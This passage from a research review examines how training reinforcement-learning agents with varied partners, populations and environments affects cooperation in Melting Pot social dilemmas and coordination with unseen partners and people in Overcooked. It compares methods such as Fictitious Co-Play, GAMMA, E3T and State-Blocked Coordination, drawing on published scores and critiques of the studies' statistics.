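Here r is the agent's own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the other players. An agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° weights the two rewards equally, and one at 90° optimises only the others' average reward. At a negative angle, an agent gains when the others lose.

In 2020, McKee, Gemp and colleagues gave populations of agents mixed orientations. In a later paper, McKee and colleagues report that this variety benefited those populations in social dilemmas, including HarvestPatch. The later paper's experiment with mixed orientations measured how differently the agents acted, but did not measure how well they did with new co-players.

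Madhushani and colleagues tested agents directly with new co-players. They trained four bots together, at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, in Melting Pot versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They added a fifth bot, at 90°, for Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward only the eater and others reward everyone or everyone else. They then froze the bots and trained a selfish agent to play against them. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of selfish bots. They also repeated both versions with two earlier checkpoints of each bot, as in Fictitious Co-Play.

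The table gives the agents' average scores in Melting Pot's test scenarios. Every method had three training runs.

| Game | Mixed bots | Selfish bots | Mixed bots with checkpoints | Selfish bots with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 |

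The best case for mixed preferences is Stag Hunt, where two players do best if both cooperate but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. The selfish bots all learned to defect, which is the safe choice, so the agent that trained with them always defected too. The agent that trained with mixed bots learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, though this raised its score by only 0.020.

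In Chicken, the agent that trained with mixed bots also adapted to its co-player, but in the opposite direction. It tended to defect against bots that cooperated and cooperate with bots that defected. This is the best response in Chicken, and it exploits unfamiliar co-players that cooperate.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent always defected. Madhushani and colleagues explain that their bots had learned only unconditional strategies, so defecting was the best response to all of them, however much their preferences varied. This strategy then performed poorly in a test that included tit-for-tat players.

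The choice of angles may have contributed to this. In a single encounter with these payoffs, an agent below about 14° prefers to defect whatever the other player does, and one above about 34° prefers to cooperate whatever the other player does. Only an agent between the two would make its choice depend on the other player, and none of the four bots was in that range. (Even such an agent would cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, the reverse of tit-for-tat.)

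Madhushani and colleagues conclude that mixed preferences improve generalisation in some situations, but their scores support this only weakly. The mixed population did better than the selfish one in two of the eight comparisons, by 0.020 and 0.007, and worse in the other six.

### Training against past policies and beyond them

Earlier versions of the agents can also provide a variety of co-players. Ranked policy memory (RPM), which Qiu, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores these versions, ranks them by the reward they earned in training, and brings back versions of different ranks as co-players. The agents therefore keep training with weak and middling players after becoming strong themselves.

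Past versions can reproduce only behaviour that the agents once had. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to go beyond that behaviour in *Bidirectional Distillation*. In each training episode, their method randomly fills some player slots with stand-ins for the learning agents. The stand-ins alternate between two phases. In the first, they learn to imitate the agents by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their own action probabilities and the agents', so they become slightly outdated copies. In the second, they increase the same divergence, which pushes them towards actions the agents would not choose.

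Feng and colleagues tested this in five Melting Pot games with five scenarios each. The table shows the average over the five scenarios for four of the methods they compared. In standard training, agents play only with each other's current versions.

| Game | Standard training | Population self-play | RPM | Bidirectional Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
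| Coop Mining | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Chicken | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Coins | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Population self-play and RPM clearly beat standard training only in Pure Coordination, where the players' interests don't conflict. In Coop Mining, Chicken and Coins, both did worse. Training with a wider range of their own behaviour apparently did not prepare the agents for unseen co-players with different aims.

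Bidirectional Distillation led in nearly every scenario, but the table doesn't show by how much, because the best method in each scenario gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however much their rewards differed. Feng and colleagues tested the method without its second phase only in Pure Coordination, where performance fell sharply, so the value of unfamiliar behaviour in the mixed-motive games is less certain. They also report only the focal agents' rewards, so a score of 1 in Chicken could come from exploiting cooperative strangers.

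### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues offer an explanation of how training selfish agents with varied co-players could produce cooperation. In their 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. The agents are sequence models, specifically small recurrent networks that take the game's history so far as input.

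The researchers used two learning methods, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement. In Predictive Policy Improvement, the agent trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. It uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, favours actions that lead to higher predicted rewards, and then retrains the network on the games it has played.

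Weis and colleagues divide the process that leads to cooperation into steps and test each separately. In the first step, as described earlier, an agent that trains only against the simple policies learns to switch to a best response during the episode.

This ability makes the agent vulnerable. A new agent trained against a frozen version of it learns extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping the larger share. For example, a player could cooperate five times in seven after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. An opponent that keeps defecting ends up with nothing, while one that always cooperates earns 0.43 points per round. An opponent that adapts will therefore cooperate, and the extorter then earns 1.29, three times as much. The extorter could not exploit an opponent that always defected.

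The A2C extorter earned about 1.25 points per round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, its victim could have averaged at most 0.5. The extorter trained by Predictive Policy Improvement earned about 0.9, which was still more than its victim earned.

Next, two extorters train against each other. If both followed the fixed rule in the example, they would eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again, so each would do better by giving way. The learning agents can give way, and each one's attempts to extort push the other to cooperate more within the episode. The updates to their networks then reinforce this across episodes.

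Training with the full mixture combines these pressures. Playing against the simple policies keeps the agents adaptable. This leaves each open to extortion by the other learner, and both end up cooperating. Consistent with this account, recordings from early in this training show the learners trying to extort each other at the start of an episode and cooperating more later.

Both comparisons described earlier ended in defection. Telling agents their opponent's identity left the mixture of opponents unchanged, so variety alone was not enough to prevent defection. The need to work out who the opponent was seems to have mattered too. When the researchers removed the simple policies for Predictive Policy Improvement, they also replaced the initial training data with random actions, so either change could have caused the defection. A2C has no such initial training and still ended in defection,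 so the missing opponents are the likelier cause.

The third step is less reliable than the others. Pairs of A2C extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later ended up in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues also report cooperation between learners that trained together, which is an easier test than meeting a learner from a separate run.

### Population size or the mixture of types

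Weis and colleagues did not vary the number of co-players, and the other experiments with mixed populations provide little more evidence about the effect of population size. Madhushani and colleagues compared populations of equal size, except when they added checkpoints. Adding checkpoints tripled the number of policies and raised scores considerably in Externality Mushrooms, but lowered five of the six scores in the other three games. The added policies were less skilled versions of the same bots, so even the gain in Externality Mushrooms may have come from a wider range of skill. Agapiou and colleagues usually trained one agent for each player in the game, so comparing their games would not separate the effect of the number of policies from that of the number of players.

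The clearest tests of population size itself gave conflicting results. Larger populations raised scores in Chen and colleagues' experiments with Chicken, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in HarvestPatch.

A larger population could still help by making the agent more likely to meet a co-player who reciprocates. Suppose one co-player in ten plays tit-for-tat and the rest are split equally between unconditional cooperators and defectors. A random population of four has a 66 per cent chance of containing no tit-for-tat player, compared with 3 per cent for a population of 32. But the reward for learning to recognise these players is small. In the ten-round game, the best policy against this mixture averages only 1.5 points more than always defecting (29.9 against 28.4). Increasing the share of reciprocators would give the agent a stronger reason to cooperate than adding more co-players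 in the same proportions.

Leibo et al. and Trivedi et al. report the co-players' rewards as well as the focal agents', but neither varies N. The two experiments that do vary N evaluate agents by their own rewards, so the gains in the Prisoner's Dilemma could reflect more cooperation or more successful exploitation. Recording the co-players' rewards in the same test games would distinguish these explanations without further training.

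## Tests with people and in unfamiliar environments

People are the unseen partners that matter most for practical use, and they do not come from the distribution that supplied the agent's training partners. They react more slowly than trained agents, make different mistakes and change how they play during a game. Researchers can record the score and also ask people what the agent was like to play with. Five studies have paired agents with people in Overcooked, each with 40 to 114 participants.

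### Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games across the five standard kitchens and earned 10 cents for every soup the team delivered. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly.

The researchers compared Fictitious Co-Play with four other agents. The first trained through self-play, and the second through population play, in which 32 agents learned together. The third trained with a model that imitated recorded human play. The fourth was the version of Fictitious Co-Play whose training partners were all fully trained.

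Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, and matched or beat the other teams in every kitchen. The table gives the method's lead over each alternative as a t statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Soups delivered | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
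| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Population play | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Training with a model of people | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Finished partners only | 14.4 | 3.0 |

The preference values are lower partly because each person gave only ten ratings. Even so, the preference over the agent trained with a model of people was only just significant (p = 0.047). Participants also preferred that agent to the population-play agent (p = 0.003), although they delivered similar numbers of soups with both.

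Recordings of the games suggest why the method worked. Fictitious Co-Play agents moved in 35 per cent of time steps, and in four of the five kitchens they moved more than the other agents, probably because they got stuck behind the person less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". Fictitious Co-Play agents also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

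These tests account for differences between participants but not between training runs. Strouse and colleagues trained only one population for population play, and another might have done better or worse.

### Sampled partners and recorded human play

Liang and colleagues tested GAMMA, a method that generates new training partners from a model of recorded games. In the test, 80 people played one-minute games with nine agents in Counter Circuit and in Multi-Strategy Counter, the kitchen that adds tomato soup. The table compares agents that trained directly with a set of partners with agents that trained with partners GAMMA generated from the same source.

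| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-Strategy Counter, direct | Multi-Strategy Counter, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recorded human play | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

A ninth agent scored highest in both kitchens, with 91.1 and 93.1. Its training partners came from a model built on the MEP population and then adjusted with human recordings.

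GAMMA's gain over MEP in Counter Circuit (p = 0.64) and the ninth agent's lead in Multi-Strategy Counter over the agent trained directly with a model of people (p = 0.43) could easily be due to chance. The analysis probably counted several observations from the same person as independent, which would make the other p-values too low. The standard error for the Fictitious Co-Play agent in Counter Circuit is 0.96 points, but if a soup earns 20 points, single games with 80 people could not give a standard error below about 1.04 at the agent's average score. The doubling of the Fictitious Co-Play score is large enough to remain significant after a correction, but some of the smaller gains may not be.

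Participants' ratings mostly followed the scores, but in Multi-Strategy Counter, the agent trained with GAMMA's model of people got better ratings than its direct counterpart despite scoring lower.

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play beat training with a model of people, but here it scored less than half as much in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues built their Fictitious Co-Play population from eight training runs instead of 32, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because going from 32 runs to eight lowered the score by only 14 per cent in the earlier tests with a human proxy. The final agent also trained for 100 million steps instead of a billion, and the kitchens and human recordings were different. Whether simulated partners beat human data therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers implement each method.

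### Why people and trained agents can rank methods differently

Testing with a human proxy, a model that imitates people, is a poor way to evaluate agents that trained with a similar proxy, because they can learn to exploit its particular habits. In Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues' best agent did no better with a proxy than the agent trained directly with a model of people, but with real people it scored 91 and the other agent scored 54.

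A low cross-play score can underestimate how well an agent would play with people. Both agents may be rigid, whereas a person can step aside for a rigid agent, and one flexible player is sometimes enough for the pair to coordinate. People also improve with practice. In Liang and colleagues' study, where about half the participants described themselves as Overcooked novices, scores rose as participants played more games.

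Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested several methods in cross-play and with people, including their own, State-Blocked Coordination. Another was E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions. The table shows the average cross-play score over the five standard kitchens, calculated from the published scores, and the average number of deliveries per game in the tests with 40 people.

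| Method | Cross-play score | Deliveries with people |
|---|---|---|
| State-Blocked Coordination | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

State-Blocked Coordination came first both in cross-play and with people, but the rest of the order changed almost completely. E3T and MEP had the two lowest cross-play scores but came second and third with people. Self-play's cross-play average is misleadingly high because it includes a score of 499 in Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can work almost independently. Without that kitchen, self-play comes last in cross-play, but E3T and MEP still score below Fictitious Co-Play and GAMMA.

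Random actions during training may have prepared E3T for people's mistakes. The Fictitious Co-Play pool, however, contained checkpoints from 10, 20 and 30 million steps but no untrained partners. Weaker partners mattered a lot in Strouse and colleagues' study, so the lack of untrained partners may have made Fictitious Co-Play look worse with people than it otherwise would have.

One response is to make the simulated partners more like people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) does this in a version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The simulated partners receive observations about 80 to 110 milliseconds late, take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then need a short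 recovery period. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. Each partner has its own delays and thresholds, so the population varies without a reward for diversity.

In cross-play, agents trained with 45 of these partners matched the best of the methods Simmons and colleagues compared, all of which used pools of about the same size. The study with people was still to come. Its design allows the rankings from people to be compared directly with those from cross-play.

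### One agent in many kitchens

These studies usually use a population to train an agent for one kitchen. In Cross-Environment Cooperation, Jha and colleagues instead trained a single self-play agent in a new, randomly generated kitchen each game, so N was 1 and all the variety came from the environment.

Jha and colleagues' generator starts with the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, moves the pots, onions, plates and serving points, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens in which the task is possible. They excluded the five standard kitchens from training and tested their agent in them. They compared it with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents that had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

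The agent trained in many kitchens still had the highest average cross-play score. In 100 other new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored 0, much like McKee and colleagues' agents trained in a single kitchen. Training the many-kitchen agent for a further 100 million steps in one standard kitchen improved its cross-play there but lowered its scores in the 100 new kitchens.

Varied kitchens may discourage fixed conventions because a memorised route stops working when the pots move. An agent trained in one kitchen can learn to go to the third square from the left and interact, but in a changing kitchen it has to learn what pots and onions are for. Jha and colleagues compared where agents went in Counter Circuit. One self-play agent had learned to go clockwise and another anticlockwise, and each used at most one pot. The agent trained in many kitchens spent time near both pots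 and both onion piles, and could work with either of the others. Random layouts and starting positions also expose the agent to many unfamiliar situations, and Gessler and colleagues found that such situations are a large part of the difficulty in Overcooked.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. With people, their agent, trained in many kitchens, outscored Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001) but not E3T. The results with people again differed from those in cross-play, where E3T scored lower than their agent. Participants nevertheless rated their agent as more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable than E3T. It also collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that its readiness to give way may mean fewer soups when the person is playing badly.

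Jha and colleagues' agent has a less certain lead over Fictitious Co-Play in cross-play. When Kang and colleagues ran the agent's code, it averaged 156 across the five standard kitchens, compared with 224 for Fictitious Co-Play, and scored higher only in Coordination Ring. Fictitious Co-Play trained in each test kitchen in both this comparison and the original, so that advantage cannot explain the reversal.

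Jha and colleagues also tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partner behaviour by adding E3T's random actions. The resulting agent scored 28 in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 without the random actions. It had also earned about half as much reward in training, and the researchers suspect it needed a larger network and more training.

### Varying both partners and kitchens

Zhang and colleagues argue that varied environments do not remove the need for varied partners. In their foraging task, two agents on a grid choose between two goals and earn a reward only when both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers reserved some goal positions and some partners for testing.

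Every method did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved. The self-play agent that had trained with many goal positions coped with new positions, but its score dropped when it met a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had trained with variety in both.

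Moving the goals discourages only conventions tied to particular squares. A rule such as "always meet at the upper goal" would work wherever the goals are, so training in many layouts does not discourage it, even though it fails with a partner that always chooses the lower goal.

Agents in Overcooked also still had conventions after varied training. Zhang and colleagues took several agents, each trained in many kitchens, and placed them in the bottom left corner of the Coordination Ring layout, holding an onion. Some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

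Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, uses these differences. It first trains six self-play agents separately, each in many generated kitchens, and keeps an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each. It then trains a new agent that meets a random kitchen and one of these 18 frozen partners in each game. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game, and it maximises:

average score − λ × prediction error

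Here λ sets the weight of the prediction task, which pushes the agent to anticipate its partner's moves.

In cross-play in the five standard kitchens, this agent did better on average than all the comparison methods, although it had not trained in any of those kitchens. It also did better than the self-play agent trained in many kitchens in another 100 new kitchens, where agents trained in a single kitchen failed. With human proxies, it again had the highest average score.

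Zhang and colleagues then tested six methods with 73 people. Each person played one 200-step game with each method, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The combined method scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, Cross-Environment Cooperation and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Participants also rated the combined method as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The study did not test E3T, which had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation with people in the earlier study.

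The combined method succeeded without unusually varied partners. Zhang and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how differently the members of each population acted in the same situations. Their population averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Only their partners had trained in many kitchens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity, but it is another case where the population with the most varied actions did not produce the best agent.

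Cross-play scores fell without the prediction task, but the researchers did not test that version with people, so the human study does not show how much prediction contributed and how much varied partners did.

### Signs that the agent recognises skill

Zhang and colleagues also looked for information about the partner in the agent's memory, the list of numbers its network carries from one step to the next. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint. For the agent they examined, the classifier's accuracy was above chance and improved during the game. The same analysis failed for a self-play agent trained in many kitchens, which had never practised with weaker partners.

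The classifier's test games probably included the same partners as its training games, so it may have partly recognised individual partners rather than their skill. This concern is reduced by a result from games with people. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same classifier to these games, the people it labelled as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The match was loose, however, and the researchers conclude that the memory captures a partner's broad skill rather than detailed intentions.

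The agent also predicted people's next movements more accurately than chance, and its predictions were better in games with higher scores. The researchers suggest that skilled players are easier to predict, though people may also move more regularly when a game is going well.

Recognising a partner's skill is useful only if the agent then acts differently. In one example from Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the nearer pot contains one onion and the other contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually uses the nearer pot, apparently because it expects the partner to add another onion. With a weak partner, it tends to walk to the other pot and complete the soup itself.

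To test this more generally, the researchers measured the mutual information between the agent's action and the partner's stage of training, within states that the agent often reached with all three kinds of partner. It was higher than with shuffled partner labels in all five kitchens and for all eight agents (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the agents adapt to their partners, but it does not show how much of the extra score comes from adapting, since a general habit of staying out of the way would also raise the score.

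### Varied partners from a single network

State-Blocked Coordination gets varied behaviour without building a separate partner population. Kang and colleagues pick a state from earlier play, such as a cook standing in a particular corner, and train a partner to avoid it. With d as the distance from that state, the partner's reward at each step becomes:

usual reward − α / (d + ε)

The weight α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The kitchen does not change, but a partner avoiding one corner has to find another way to work. A single network learns to do this for any blocked state it receives as input.

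The focal agent learns at the same time, playing about half its games with copies of itself and half with the avoiding partner. It earns the usual reward and gets no information about which state is blocked, so it has to cope with whatever detour its partner takes.

Some states are essential to the task. A partner that avoids the plates can't serve soup, so the agent would learn little from training with it. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much blocking each state would lower the expected return (ΔV), and choose which states to block with probability proportional to e^(−βΔV). β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so all states are equally likely to be blocked at first. By the end, if blocking one state would lower the expected return by 2 units more than blocking another, it is chosen only 14 per cent as often.

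Kang and colleagues first tested State-Blocked Coordination in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and try to cover four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play, with ten partner runs, scored 236, and State-Blocked Coordination scored 957. If all 24 assignments were equally common, ten runs would include a given assignment 35 per cent of the time, so the coverage model would also predict a poor result for Fictitious Co-Play.

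In Overcooked, leaving out the avoiding partners lowered the average cross-play score from 279 to 126, and leaving out the agent's own copies instead lowered it to 145. The lead over other methods may be somewhat inflated, because Kang and colleagues chose α and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen after comparing cross-play scores, while the other methods used the same settings in every kitchen. MEP also had only four partners.

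The study with 40 people is a better test, since the researchers did not tune the method on those games. Each person played 35 one-minute games, covering seven methods in all five kitchens. State-Blocked Coordination had the highest score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork.

### The number of partners and the amount of training

A large population is not sufficient for good play with people. People delivered far fewer soups with the version of Fictitious Co-Play that lacked early checkpoints than with the full version, although both used 32 partner runs and the same amount of training. Population play also did worse than Fictitious Co-Play, although it had 32 agents, each trained for a billion steps, and so had close to the same total training. A population trained in only one kitchen may not help at all in an unfamiliar one.

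Agents can learn to play well with people without a separately trained population of partners. Cross-Environment Cooperation agents trained only with themselves as partners, yet they did better with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents. More training cannot explain the difference, because both kinds of agent trained for 3 billion steps, and Fictitious Co-Play needed a separate agent for each kitchen. E3T, which also trains without a partner population, did well with people too.

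State-Blocked Coordination is weaker evidence against the need for many partners. Its avoiding partner is one network, but it follows a different policy for each blocked state, so N is large by the usual definition. The method does show that training with varied partners can take little compute. It used 30 million steps in total across both networks, the same as self-play, and took about two and a half hours per kitchen, compared with just over three for Fictitious Co-Play. Cross-Environment Cooperation took 44 hours, although that single run covered all five kitchens.

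GAMMA comes closest to testing the effect of N with people, because it replaces a small population with practically unlimited partners while the focal agent trains for the same number of steps. However, recording games and training the generative model require extra computation. None of the five studies varied the number of partner runs while keeping the rest of the method fixed, so the evidence for the plateau at about 32 runs in Fictitious Co-Play still comes from tests with a human proxy.

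The comparison between Zhang and colleagues' combined method and Cross-Environment Cooperation is less well matched. The combined method trained a focal agent and six partners for 3 billion steps each, a total of 21 billion, while a single self-play agent needs only 3 billion. Jha and colleagues reported that their agent was still improving at 3 billion steps, so longer self-play might remove some of the combined method's lead. Longer training would probably help less in the foraging task, where self-play does not penalise an agent for keeping a convention that works in every environment. Training one agent in many kitchens for 21 billion steps, with the same prediction task, would show how much the six partners add.
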